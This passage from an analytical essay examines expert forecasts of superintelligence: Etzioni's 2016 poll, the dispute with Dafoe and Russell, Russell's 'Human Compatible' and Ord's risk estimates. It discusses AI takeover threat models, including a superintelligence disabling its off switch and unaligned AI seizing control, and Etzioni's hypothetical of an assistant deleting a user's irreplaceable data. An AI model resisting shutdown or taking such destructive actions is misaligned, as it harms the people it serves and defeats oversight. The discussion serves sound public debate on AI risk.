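Etzioni suspected that Müller and Bostrom's respondents leaned towards early dates because so many came from conferences on AGI. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows. The society gives that title for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Eighty fellows (41%) answered, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. Müller and Bostrom had heard from only 29 of the most cited authors, so Etzioni had a much larger sample of established researchers.

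According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the single question began with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The fellows apparently chose from four answers.

| Answer | Period, counted from March 2016 | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
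| In the next 10 years | to 2026 | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 2026 to 2041 | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | after 2041 | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprinted some of the comments he quoted. One fellow expected superintelligence to take "way, way, way more than 25 years" and probably centuries. Another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and "the 'Donald Trump' of AI".

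Journalists took the poll as good news. In *A.I. Experts*, a report for the website Inverse, Brown told readers that they had little to worry about because the "singularity" was still decades away. That might not have reassured readers in their twenties, who could expect to be alive then.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

In a reply also published by MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell said Etzioni had missed why the book was influential. They thought people took it seriously because Bostrom explained clearly why a superintelligent machine might do great harm and why work on the problem should start well in advance. They quoted the preface, where Bostrom said he was not arguing that a breakthrough was imminent. Etzioni had called surveys Bostrom's main source of data on when human-level AI would arrive, but Bostrom's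 explanation of why control is hard does not depend on the surveys.

They also objected to what Etzioni inferred from the answers. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom had written that the medians in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates. By Etzioni's reasoning, neither man thought superintelligence was a threat. That conclusion follows only if people can safely ignore anything more than 25 years away, and Etzioni's respondents hadn't said so. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that, by the same rule, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. In *Human Compatible*, Russell later made a similar point about an asteroid. Both comparisons show that distance alone is a poor reason to neglect a danger, though AI may be less well understood than a warming climate, which scientists can already measure.

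Dafoe and Russell's most damaging point was that Etzioni's headline told readers few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity, when he hadn't asked any experts about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and according to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the most cited authors who responded gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. The published averages for that group are consistent with this, at 13% for "on balance bad" and 8% for "extremely bad", though the figures are rough because the group had only 29 people.

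The reply has weak points too. Dafoe and Russell said Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable. The fellows had not said how sure they were, so that headline would also have been misleading. Dafoe and Russell also named Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky as people who had warned of the risks, and said that to their knowledge none had called superintelligent AI imminent. In his 1965 remark, Good allowed 35 years, so this is true of him only if 35 years is too long to count as imminent.

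Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Donald Trump, and said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email and Bostrom had accepted. He maintained his article's main point, that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data. He also wrote that he and his critics agreed the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied, and that "time will tell" on their remaining differences.

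### The two surveys side by side

The 25 years in Etzioni's survey would end in March 2041. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and the most cited authors, the group most like the AAAI fellows, had given it the same chance by 2050. Neither date contradicts Etzioni's "more than 25 years", because superintelligence is a harder milestone than HLMI. Its chance of arriving by 2041 can't be higher than HLMI's, and should be a good deal lower.

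The earlier survey allows a rough estimate of how much lower. The estimate treats the most cited authors' median answers as one person's forecast, including a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 50% chance within thirty. It assumes that probability rises in a straight line from each point to the next, that HLMI had no chance of arriving before 2013, and that the expected gap between HLMI and superintelligence is the same whenever HLMI arrives. This gives about an 8% chance of superintelligence by 2041. The same calculation for all 170 respondents gives about 17%. Someone with either forecast who had to pick one of Etzioni's answers would pick "in more than 25 years", so Dafoe and Russell were right that the two surveys were compatible. The 8% is close to Etzioni's 7.5% mostly by luck, since his figure is a share of people and the other is a probability.

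Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, was less sure that the surveys were comparable. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, he noted that their results looked similar if Etzioni was asking for the date by which HLMI was 90% likely. But Etzioni hadn't said how confident the fellows should be before naming a period, and the four answers he offered were very broad.

Walsh ran a better test of Etzioni's suspicion in early 2017. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and their three probabilities, and got answers from 200 authors at leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The AI authors' median dates were 2035 for a 10% chance, 2061 for 50% and 2109 for 90%. The robotics experts gave 2033, 2065 and 2118. Readers of a news website, most of them presumably not experts, gave 2039 for 50%, almost the same as the 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

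These results suggest that Etzioni was right that the earlier survey overstated experts' confidence in early arrival. They also support Bostrom's own correction, because both of Walsh's expert groups put their 90% dates after 2100. If Etzioni had asked Walsh's question, he could have shown that the 2040 median was probably too early, but he would have been agreeing with part of Bostrom's first chapter.

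### What a poll could have shown

A poll about dates could have weakened Bostrom's case for starting early, though it couldn't refute his claim that a superintelligence would be hard to control. If nearly all the fellows had said that superintelligence was at least a thousand years away, there would have been much less reason to start preparing in 2016.

The answer options in Etzioni's poll were too broad to show this. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 and someone who expected it in 2500 would both have chosen "in more than 25 years". The first might well have thought research should start at once, and the second might have agreed with Ng. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, wrote that many respondents would have chosen an option of several centuries if Etzioni had offered one. That may be so, but we can't know from the poll how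 many would have.

The "never" answers were a more direct challenge, because nobody needs to control superintelligence if it is impossible. Only a quarter of the fellows, however, thought people would never achieve it. Dafoe and Russell replied with the example of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed the prospect of energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that relying on experts who call something impossible is dangerous when the stakes are high, though one case doesn't show how often such experts are wrong.

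### Etzioni's fair complaint

Etzioni had better reason to complain about how people used the survey. Bostrom gave no figures of his own, so a reader who wanted a date from the book would naturally take the survey's 2040. Müller and Bostrom had also used the experts' dates as one argument for starting research. Etzioni could fairly answer that argument with another poll, even though the book made a stronger argument for starting research.

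Some readers treated Bostrom as a forecaster. BioEdge opened its report by asking whether readers would live long enough for a superintelligent machine to enslave them, and said that Bostrom had often made headlines by predicting that they might. As evidence, it quoted his passage about children playing with a faintly ticking bomb, but left out his remark on the next page that the explosion might be many decades off.

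In an October 2016 interview with Scientific American, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Etzioni said that when Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates warned about AI, they always added that the danger would come "eventually" or "could" come, and that this qualifier "gets lost in translation". But when he was asked about human-level AI, he misdescribed his own poll. He said he had asked the fellows when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense", when he had actually asked them about superintelligence, which could come much later.

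Etzioni's disagreement with Bostrom about timing was small. He told Scientific American that it was "absolutely" possible that AI would doom humanity over a thousand years, and he told Carmichael that the danger was reasonable to think about on a scale of fifty or a hundred years or more. Bostrom had said only that superintelligence was somewhat likely this century. Etzioni objected to letting the distant danger draw attention away from jobs, weapons and discrimination by AI systems, and a poll on arrival dates can't settle that question of priorities. He later proposed watching for warning signs, such as fully self-driving cars, according to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum.

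Etzioni also had an objection that didn't depend on timing. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017), a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, he quoted Ng's comparison with approval but spent more time arguing that intelligence and autonomy are separate. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players, could choose its next move but couldn't decide to play a different game. If engineers can make machines more intelligent without giving them more freedom to act, Bostrom's conclusion is doubtful no matter when superintelligence arrives. Etzioni also wanted every AI system to have an off switch that it couldn't disable. Bostrom's argument implies that no such switch would work on a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

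In the same lecture, Etzioni imagined asking an assistant on his laptop to free up space on the hard drive, only for it to delete a dataset that had taken him years to assemble, then a funding proposal and every copy of it. He said a machine needs common sense to know what counts as harm, and that common sense had been one of the hardest things to give it. Bostrom was worried about the same kind of mistake in a machine that people could no longer switch off.

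## Russell's Human Compatible (2019)

In 2016, Russell answered Etzioni's poll by putting superintelligence more than 25 years away. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gave a figure of about eighty years, one page after explaining why he usually refuses to give any. In a preface close in spirit to Bostrom's, he writes that nobody can predict the timeline of AI's development, but that people must still plan for machines that make far better decisions in the real world than humans do.

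### Reasons for refusing, and the eighty years

Russell gives three reasons for not naming a date. First, past predictions were wrong, including ones he quotes from Simon and Minsky. Second, there is no clear threshold to predict. He expects superhuman systems for biomedical research, corporate planning and other fields well before a completely general one, and thinks these "partially superintelligent" systems will raise many of the same problems. Third, superintelligence requires conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody can predict when they will come. He cites John McCarthy, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and guessed that it would take between five and 500 years.

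Russell doesn't spell it out, but the point about thresholds implies that if partly superintelligent systems already bring some of the danger, people have less time to prepare than any predicted date for the fully general system suggests, including his own.

Russell calls his timeline of "say, eighty years" considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. Eighty years from publication is 2099, and he put the typical expectation for human-level AI around the middle of the century. His own figure is for superintelligence, a different milestone, but the difference matters less for him than for most forecasters. He told Martin Ford in an interview for the 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence* that a machine able to read beyond kindergarten level would soon have read every book ever written and would shoot past any human.

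It is less clear what kind of forecast the eighty years is. Russell told Ford that a numerical prediction felt "quite futile", but when pressed he sometimes said he expected AGI in his children's lifetime. He admitted to "hedging a bit", because medicine might lengthen their lives. Danny Fortson, who interviewed him for The Times of London around the book's publication, took the same answer to mean the next 70 or 80 years and reported that Russell thought he was probably wrong.

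Russell says that AI will probably arrive within eighty years, which could mean that his median date is 2050 or 2090. When he sets the eighty years beside the dates other researchers expect, it reads like his own median, but he never says whether it is. He bases the number on how long a child might live, without any calculation about AI. He was readier to estimate when driverless cars would work, which he called "a concrete question", and told Ford that people would be lucky to have them within five years.

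### The missing breakthroughs

Russell is more confident that people have "some breathing space", because superintelligence requires several major breakthroughs, which he describes in most of the rest of the chapter. One is for machines to understand language well enough to learn from books. NELL, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, collected more than 120 million beliefs from the web between 2010 and 2018, but it assigned confidence to only 3% of them, and people had to remove errors such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States. Another is for machines to build new concepts on top of old ones, as physicists did over the centuries before they could detect gravitational waves.

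Another missing ability was planning over long periods. Russell told Ford that AlphaZero, a program that had mastered chess and Go, looked 20 or 30 steps ahead, while a person typing one paragraph sends tens of millions of commands to the muscles. People manage this by planning in large units, such as writing a chapter or flying to Paris, and nobody knew how to make a machine invent such units on its own.

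Bostrom's 1998 paper started from the speed of computers, but Russell thinks charts of computing power are meaningless as forecasts, because a faster machine with the wrong method just gives the wrong answer sooner. He expected that once researchers had solved the problems he listed, there might be more to solve, "but not very many more". Language models have since made several of his examples look dated.

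In an interview for The Daily Telegraph, de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, quotes him as counting "at least half a dozen significant steps" still to go. The number makes a large difference to the chance of early arrival. Suppose that breakthroughs come one after another, that each has the same chance of coming in any year, and that the whole series takes eighty years on average. If only one is missing, the chance that it comes within twenty years is

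1 − e^(−20/80) ≈ 22%

If six are missing, each takes about 13 years on average, so researchers should expect 1.5 of them in twenty years. The chance of all six in that time is

1 − e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2! + 1.5³/3! + 1.5⁴/4! + 1.5⁵/5!) ≈ 0.4%

Under these assumptions, Russell is right that needing several breakthroughs provides breathing space, even if nobody can predict any one of them. But the assumptions are generous, because researchers can work on all six problems at once. Russell also told Ford that breakthroughs would probably come quickly because so much money and talent was going into AI. One idea can also solve several problems. In the book's first chapter, Russell writes that from about 2011 deep learning brought dramatic advances in speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation, which he counts among the field's most important open problems. If that happened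 again, two breakthroughs could be enough to solve all six problems.

Russell didn't think the breathing space was guaranteed either. He told de Quetteville that the remaining steps could happen "overnight", and that he knew "serious, prominent researchers" who gave the world only five years.

### The World Economic Forum episode

At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, someone asked Russell when superintelligent AI might arrive. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which nobody may attribute remarks to the people present, but as an extra precaution he began his answer with "Strictly off the record". He said that, barring catastrophes in the meantime, it would probably arrive in the lifetime of his children, who were still young and might live much longer than many of the people in the room.

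Less than two hours later, The Daily Telegraph published an article headlined "'Sociopathic' robots could overrun the human race within a generation". It cited Russell's remarks and included images of rampaging Terminator robots.

The story comes from Russell himself. The World Economic Forum's *A Brave New World?* (2015), a page from that January's programme, lists him on a panel that was on the record and webcast live. If he remembers the rules correctly, he must have given the answer at another session.

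Russell's estimate was distorted even though it was vague. A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, so the headline cut his estimate to roughly a third. It also left out his condition about catastrophes and turned an answer about timing into a claim about a robot attack. If he had declined to give a date, there would at least have been no number to shorten.

By 2019 Russell was refusing interviews unless the newspaper agreed not to use a picture of the Terminator, but according to Fortson, a recent review of *Human Compatible* had been illustrated with one.

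The interview with de Quetteville shows how easily the shortest estimate can get the most attention. Russell mentioned half a dozen missing steps as well as his colleagues' estimate of five years, but right after the five-year figure the article remarks that this is not long to put safeguards together. A reader could finish it believing that Russell expected superintelligence by the mid-2020s.

A distant date can also be used against Russell. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, retold the Forum story and then argued that other risks mattered more within the same lifetime. She thought that today's children were in more danger from global warming or a world war than from superintelligence, and that only "a few" brilliant people should work on superintelligence. By then Russell had published his estimate in a book, along with his reasons for distrusting it, which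 was probably safer than giving it at a conference.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's first argument for preparing anyway comes from nuclear physics. He and Dafoe had already used Rutherford's "moonshine" speech against Etzioni. The book tells the story at more length and uses it to show how quickly a breakthrough can come. After reading The Times's report of the speech, the Hungarian physicist Szilard thought of a chain reaction in which neutrons released from one nucleus would set off the next. Rutherford's prediction was "never", Russell told Ford, "and the truth was about 16 hours". Szilard filed a secret patent for a reactor the following year.

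Russell concludes that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy when humanity's future is at stake. He compares AI researchers who deny that AI will succeed to a bus driver who speeds toward a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. He thought success "quite unlikely" in the next few years but considered it prudent to assume that progress could be quick.

One sudden discovery doesn't show how often discoveries are sudden. Russell chose a case in which a leading expert was too pessimistic, but Simon and Minsky, whom he quotes later in the book, were too optimistic. Physicists have also worked on fusion power since the 1950s, and for most of that time it has seemed a few decades away. To estimate how often breakthroughs come without warning, someone would have to collect many expert forecasts, both optimistic and pessimistic, and compare them with what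 happened.

Russell also exaggerates when he writes that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than a day. The principle came to Szilard without warning, but he didn't know which element would sustain the reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't find the evidence that uranium splits until December 1938. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining reaction in December 1942, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, twelve years after Szilard's idea.

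If AI followed the same course, people would have some years to prepare after the decisive idea, provided they recognised it. Russell's account suggests they might not use those years well. He writes that Szilard's idea came at the start of an arms race with Nazi Germany, when there was no chance of developing the technology for the greater good. A new idea in software may also take much less time to put into practice than one for a nuclear weapon, because nobody has to build factories to enrich uranium first.

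The story also fits awkwardly with the breathing space, because Szilard supplied one missing idea and Russell thinks AI lacks several. He responds that superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly "if just one conceptual breakthrough were needed". That makes the nuclear case most relevant when a single step remains. People might not know they had reached that point, since researchers may learn how many steps were needed only after taking the last one.

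### The asteroid due in 2069

In his second argument, Russell responds to people who say that human-level AI is decades away and therefore no cause for worry. He replies that the reasons for concern "are not predicated on imminence", and quotes Bostrom's preface in support. He argues that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, fifty years after the book came out, governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know in advance how much time they needed.

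If the danger arrives in year T and preparation takes L years, the latest safe year to start is

T − L

If an asteroid were due in 2069, work would have to start by 2054 if it takes 15 years and by 2019 if it takes 50. Russell used this example against Ng's remark about Mars in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the book. But the example supports starting immediately only if the work might take about as long as the time left.

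Russell had some reason to expect the work to be slow. He wanted the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, and he told Fortson that researchers would resist hearing that their foundations were wrong. He guessed that in ten years they would say they had always agreed with him. He also wanted research and education to prepare people for life in a world where machines do most of the work, and said this would take decades.

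Under this formula, however, Russell's own figure of eighty years seems to leave no need to hurry. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in 2099 and preparation took thirty years, people could wait until 2069 to start. His figure therefore can't justify starting in 2019. Like Bostrom, he needs a real chance of early arrival, which he takes from Szilard, and the possibility that preparation will be slow. He writes that the timing of superhuman AI is less predictable than that of climate change, so AI "might arrive considerably sooner than expected", but he doesn't add that it might equally arrive considerably later.

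The asteroid differs from AI in that astronomers would know when it would hit, what kind of object it was and roughly what it would do. Russell mentions a better comparison in passing, which is the work NASA was already doing on planetary defence without a date for any impact. NASA knew of no asteroid that posed a significant risk in the next hundred years, and about 74% of near-Earth objects more than 460 feet across remained undiscovered. But it knew what an asteroid was, and in 2022 it could test a method by crashing a spacecraft into a harmless one and measuring the change in its orbit. In 2019 there was no harmless superintelligence on which to run a similar test. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Russell’s Human Compatible* on Overcoming Bias, thought the situation was more like hearing about nuclear weapons in 1500.

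Russell had used another comparison in a talk at a London art gallery in 2013. He asked the audience to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. In a later version, humanity answers with an automatic out-of-office reply. The aliens are a better stand-in for something whose nature nobody knows, but they too give a date, and nobody has one for AI.

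An asteroid also strikes all at once, whereas Russell told Fortson that he expected AI to arrive gradually, through a series of advances. Scott Alexander (2020), in *Book Review: Human Compatible*, noted that Russell argues for a much weaker claim than Bostrom does, because he doesn't assume a fast takeoff. This makes the book easier to accept, but it also weakens the case for early work, because Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would make most of that work obsolete. However, if Russell is right about partly superintelligent systems, the first dangers come well before 2099.

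The last difference is that people are building AI themselves. Russell's direct reply to Ng takes this into account by comparing current AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The organisers of such an expedition could postpone its launch, which they could not do with an asteroid.

### Russell's statements in 2025 and 2026

Russell did not call for AI research to be postponed. He wrote that people discussing badly specified objectives generally avoided proposing limits on the research, and that nobody had suggested a plausible regulation to curtail it. He also quoted with approval Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers agree that we shouldn't panic and that we should get "a couple of bright people" to start on the problem.

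Russell's view of how far away AGI is seems to have changed less than his view of what to do about it. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a February 2026 podcast, reports him saying that AGI is still several major breakthroughs away and that companies have hidden the limits of their methods by making systems larger. He wrote nearly the same thing in 2019, though the summary is second-hand.

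*The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a December interview on The Diary Of CEO, links Russell to a much earlier date. Its subtitle suggests that 2030 might be "the point of no return", and its description says the interview will explain how AGI could replace humans by that year. Producers write such titles to attract an audience, and this one is no better evidence of Russell's own forecast than the Telegraph's headline was in 2015.

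Even so, his warnings have become more urgent. In June 2026 he said that humanity was losing control of AI, according to *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), a German news report. Someone can consistently believe that AGI is several breakthroughs away and that the danger is urgent, if preparation is going badly enough. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell said the head of one AI company thought a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best anyone could hope for, because governments wouldn't regulate AI without one. If so, the time needed to prepare includes the wait for a disaster. Russell also said that chief executives who tried to slow down would lose their jobs.

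Russell now wants developers to prove that AGI is safe and benefits people before they build it, whenever that may be. He said this in January 2026, when a reporter asked him what rules he would impose on companies working towards AGI or superintelligence (Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026). He conceded that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane.

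## Ord's The Precipice (2020)

Ord published *The Precipice* in March 2020, five months after Russell's book. He gives about a one in two chance that within the coming century people will develop AI able to outdo them at almost every task, but he doesn't predict a year. He gives about a one in ten chance that unaligned AI, whose aims differ from the ones people intend, will cause an existential catastrophe in the same period.

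He made similar estimates for other dangers so that readers could compare them. He put engineered pandemics at one in 30, nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each, and asteroids and comets at one in a million. His total for all existential risks was one in six. In a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*), Ord said it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book about these risks and call them only "serious" or "severe", because readers couldn't tell whether he meant one in a million or something much higher. Bostrom had recommended such numbers but given none of his own.

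### From one in two to one in ten

The book doesn't spell out how one in two becomes one in ten. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books worked it out in a footnote in February 2021, but Ord had already done the sum aloud in the podcast. He thought that if people created something more intelligent than themselves, they had an 80% chance of staying in charge of their future. That leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe:

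chance of AGI within a century × chance of catastrophe if AGI comes = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord's estimate of one in ten therefore implies a risk of one in five if AGI arrives this century. Anyone who was certain it would, and otherwise agreed with Ord, would have to double his estimate.

Ord counts as a catastrophe any outcome in which people permanently lose control of their future, although readers often describe his figure as if it covered only extinction. He told Wiblin and colleagues that even an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone. He also dates a catastrophe from the moment when nobody can prevent it any more. For an asteroid, that would be the last day a mission to deflect it could still succeed, which might be years before the impact.

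Ord also assumed in his estimates, including the one in ten for AI, that people would respond to the danger and do some of the work he was asking for. He put the total risk for the century at about one in three if humanity mostly kept ignoring these threats, and halved it because he expected near misses and clear evidence of AI's power to make people take the threats more seriously. He gave no separate figure for AI without that response. If the response also halved the risk from AI, the risk without it would be one in five overall and two in five once AGI arrived.

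### What Ord took from the 2016 survey

Ord cites Grace's 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, which put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2061. He cautions that the survey is better evidence of what experts find plausible than of when AGI will actually arrive, and he notes that the experts disagreed widely. He concludes only that they consider AGI plausible within a decade and more likely than not within a century, and he takes this as his starting point.

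That is a sensible way to use a survey in which a change of wording moved the date for a 50% chance by 77 years, from 2061 to 2138. Ord reports the later date in an endnote, along with a 10% chance by 2036, and says the estimate may be quite unstable. His own estimate of one in two falls between the two results, because by 2120, a century after the book, the first implies a chance well above 50% and the second a chance a little below it.

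*Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), a shortened excerpt from the book in the magazine Nautilus, keeps the median date of 2061 but omits both the 10% chance by 2025 and Ord's advice to interpret the median with care. Its readers therefore saw no sign that Ord distrusted the date.

Ord relied on the experts for the chance of AGI, but used his own estimate of 20% for the chance that it would end badly. Half the respondents to the same survey gave at least a 5% probability that AGI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Ord found this remarkable, and asked in how many other fields a typical leading researcher would say the same of the field's ultimate goal. But 5% is only a quarter of his own figure. Using the typical expert's answer for both probabilities would give an overall risk of 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%.

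The two questions aren't identical, since people could lose control of their future without an outcome that every respondent would call extremely bad. Ord gave the higher figure mainly because the few people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and weren't very hopeful. They knew the problem better than most of the survey's respondents, but many had chosen to work on it because they already thought it was hard.

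### "Decades, not years"

Etzioni had called the existential risk from AI "very much a fringe argument". Ord replies by listing AI researchers who took the risk seriously, including Russell and Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist. He also cites more results from the 2016 survey, in which 70% of respondents agreed with Russell's broad argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous, and 48% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, against 12% who wanted less.

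Ord then argues that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. People who play down the risk say that human-level AI is probably decades away and that regulating AI research immediately would be a great mistake. According to Ord, those who urge caution agree that the time to AGI is "decades, not years", and they typically ask for alignment research, not regulation. The two sides still disagree about whether a possible existential threat that looks decades away should concern people now, and Ord thinks it should.

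This is a fair description of the 2016 dispute, in which Etzioni and Russell both put superintelligence more than 25 years away. It also makes Ord's case easier to accept, because a reader can agree with Etzioni about the date and still want the research. But it doesn't cover every objection, because Etzioni's point about intelligence and autonomy was not about dates.

"Decades, not years" is the closest Ord comes in the book to an ordinary forecast, but it is also a stronger claim than his evidence from a few pages earlier supports. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, that was a 10% chance within five years of publication. Not everyone who was worried agreed on decades either, since Russell knew serious researchers who expected superintelligence in five years. Ord was probably describing where most of the probability lay, but he presented it as a point of agreement and attached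 no odds.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Ord thinks some of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "conservative". He quotes Szilard's account of early conversations with Fermi about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was "to assume that it would happen and take all the necessary precautions".

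At a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, Ord saw everyone agree that uncertainty about timelines called for conservative assumptions. Half of them meant allowing for disappointingly slow progress, and the other half meant allowing for the danger coming unfortunately early. Many of the participants later signed an open letter calling for work to make AI robust and beneficial.

Both habits can be reasonable. A company that needs income from a new product should assume that the product will be late, and an engineer who designs a flood wall should assume that the water will be high. Each guards against the worse mistake. Two people could do the same with a single forecast. Using the 2016 survey, someone counting on AI to cure a disease might plan for it to arrive after 2061, while someone building safeguards might want them ready by 2025. Neither would be predicting that AI would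 arrive at the time they planned for.

Szilard's meaning suits a danger that people get only one chance to deal with, but it has drawbacks. A planner who always assumes the earliest plausible arrival will pass over research that takes thirty years, which could be the most valuable research if AI comes late. The planner also has nothing like the flood engineer's records of past floods, which help the engineer judge what height is enough.

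Fermi's example also shows how vague a verbal estimate can be. In 1939 he called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility". As Szilard remembered it, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% wasn't remote if people might die of it. Less than four years later, Fermi was in charge of the first reactor. Ord's estimate for AI is also 10%, and like Rabi, he doesn't consider that remote.

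### Two reasons to start

Ord writes that current and foreseeable systems pose no threat to humanity at large, but he says that "time is of the essence" and gives two reasons.

The first is that progress may be sudden. Researchers could make an unexpected breakthrough, or developers could rapidly scale up the first intelligent systems by running them on thousands of times as much hardware or letting them improve themselves. A breakthrough would bring AGI sooner than people expected, which was Russell's worry, while rapid scaling would shorten the time between AGI and something far more capable, which was Bostrom's.

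The second reason is that people may need more than a couple of decades to prepare for such a large change, which would matter even if AGI's arrival surprised no one. Suppose that preparation takes 25 years, so that work begun in 2020 offers protection from 2045. If the probability in the 2016 survey's first answer rises in a straight line from 10% in 2025 to 50% in 2061, AGI has about a 32% chance of arriving before the protection does. Starting in 2030 raises that to about 43%. With the survey's second answer, the figures are about 14% and 17%, so a ten-year delay adds about four percentage points instead of eleven. The reason for starting early holds with either answer, but it is much stronger with the first.

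Ord had no evidence that preparation would take decades, and he wrote only that it may. In the podcast, he also conceded to the sceptics that work done before anyone knows what form AI will take might achieve less than the same amount of work done later. He had written about this trade-off in a 2014 essay. He was much less worried about a system that only answered questions than about one that acted on its own goals, and if AI turned out to be the question-answering kind, some of the early work would have prepared for the wrong kind of system.

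### Criticism of the one in ten

Ord's caption to his table of risks says that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, which he puts at one in ten, that means roughly 3% to 30%. Michael Aird, a researcher who admired the book, thought this was surprisingly precise for such a subject (Aird, 2020, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). He suspected that the uncertainty might cover several powers of ten even after years of study. He also couldn't tell which AI risks the estimate included. Ord writes mainly about an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions a slow slide into a future run by AI systems and the deliberate misuse of powerful ones. If the one in ten leaves those out, Ord's total for AI should be higher.

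The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any probability of this kind (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate how often large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have seen. Nobody has records of AI takeovers or a tested theory of them, so a forecaster can offer only a judgement, and people who have thought hard about the question disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. Ord's figure isn't directly comparable,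 since it includes outcomes short of extinction and runs twenty years longer, but a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, so his figure is within the range of their estimates.

This criticism weakens Ord's one in five estimate for catastrophe more than his one in two estimate for AGI. Surveys give some support, however shaky, to the chance of AGI, while the chance of catastrophe rests on Ord's reading of how alignment research was going. He was open about this, telling Wiblin and colleagues that the pages on each risk wouldn't compel readers to accept his number, and that he was reporting what he thought because readers would want to know. Narayanan and Kapoor were also writing about government policy, above all burdensome restrictions such as limits on releasing AI models openly, which they think a state must be able to justify to people who doubt the risk. Ord was asking mainly for research,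 which costs far less and doesn't restrict anyone's freedom.

A newer objection concerns how Ord's table ranks risks. If someone guesses the size of many dangers and each guess contains random error, the top-ranked danger is likely to be there partly because its size was overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated such a ranking and found that it typically exaggerated the top risk by a factor of more than 50,000. A correction that large would cut Ord's estimate of one in ten to less than one in 500,000. The objection is right about the direction of the bias, and Ord's table doesn't correct for it, but the size of the bias depends on how much error the guesses are assumed to contain. titotal calls the result highly uncertain and says the article isn't rigorous science.

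Other readers thought Ord was too hopeful. In the online thread *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, someone asked why his estimate was so much more optimistic than the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One person replied that the average answer in a survey of people working on long-term AI risk was closer to Ord's.

### Would one in a hundred be enough?

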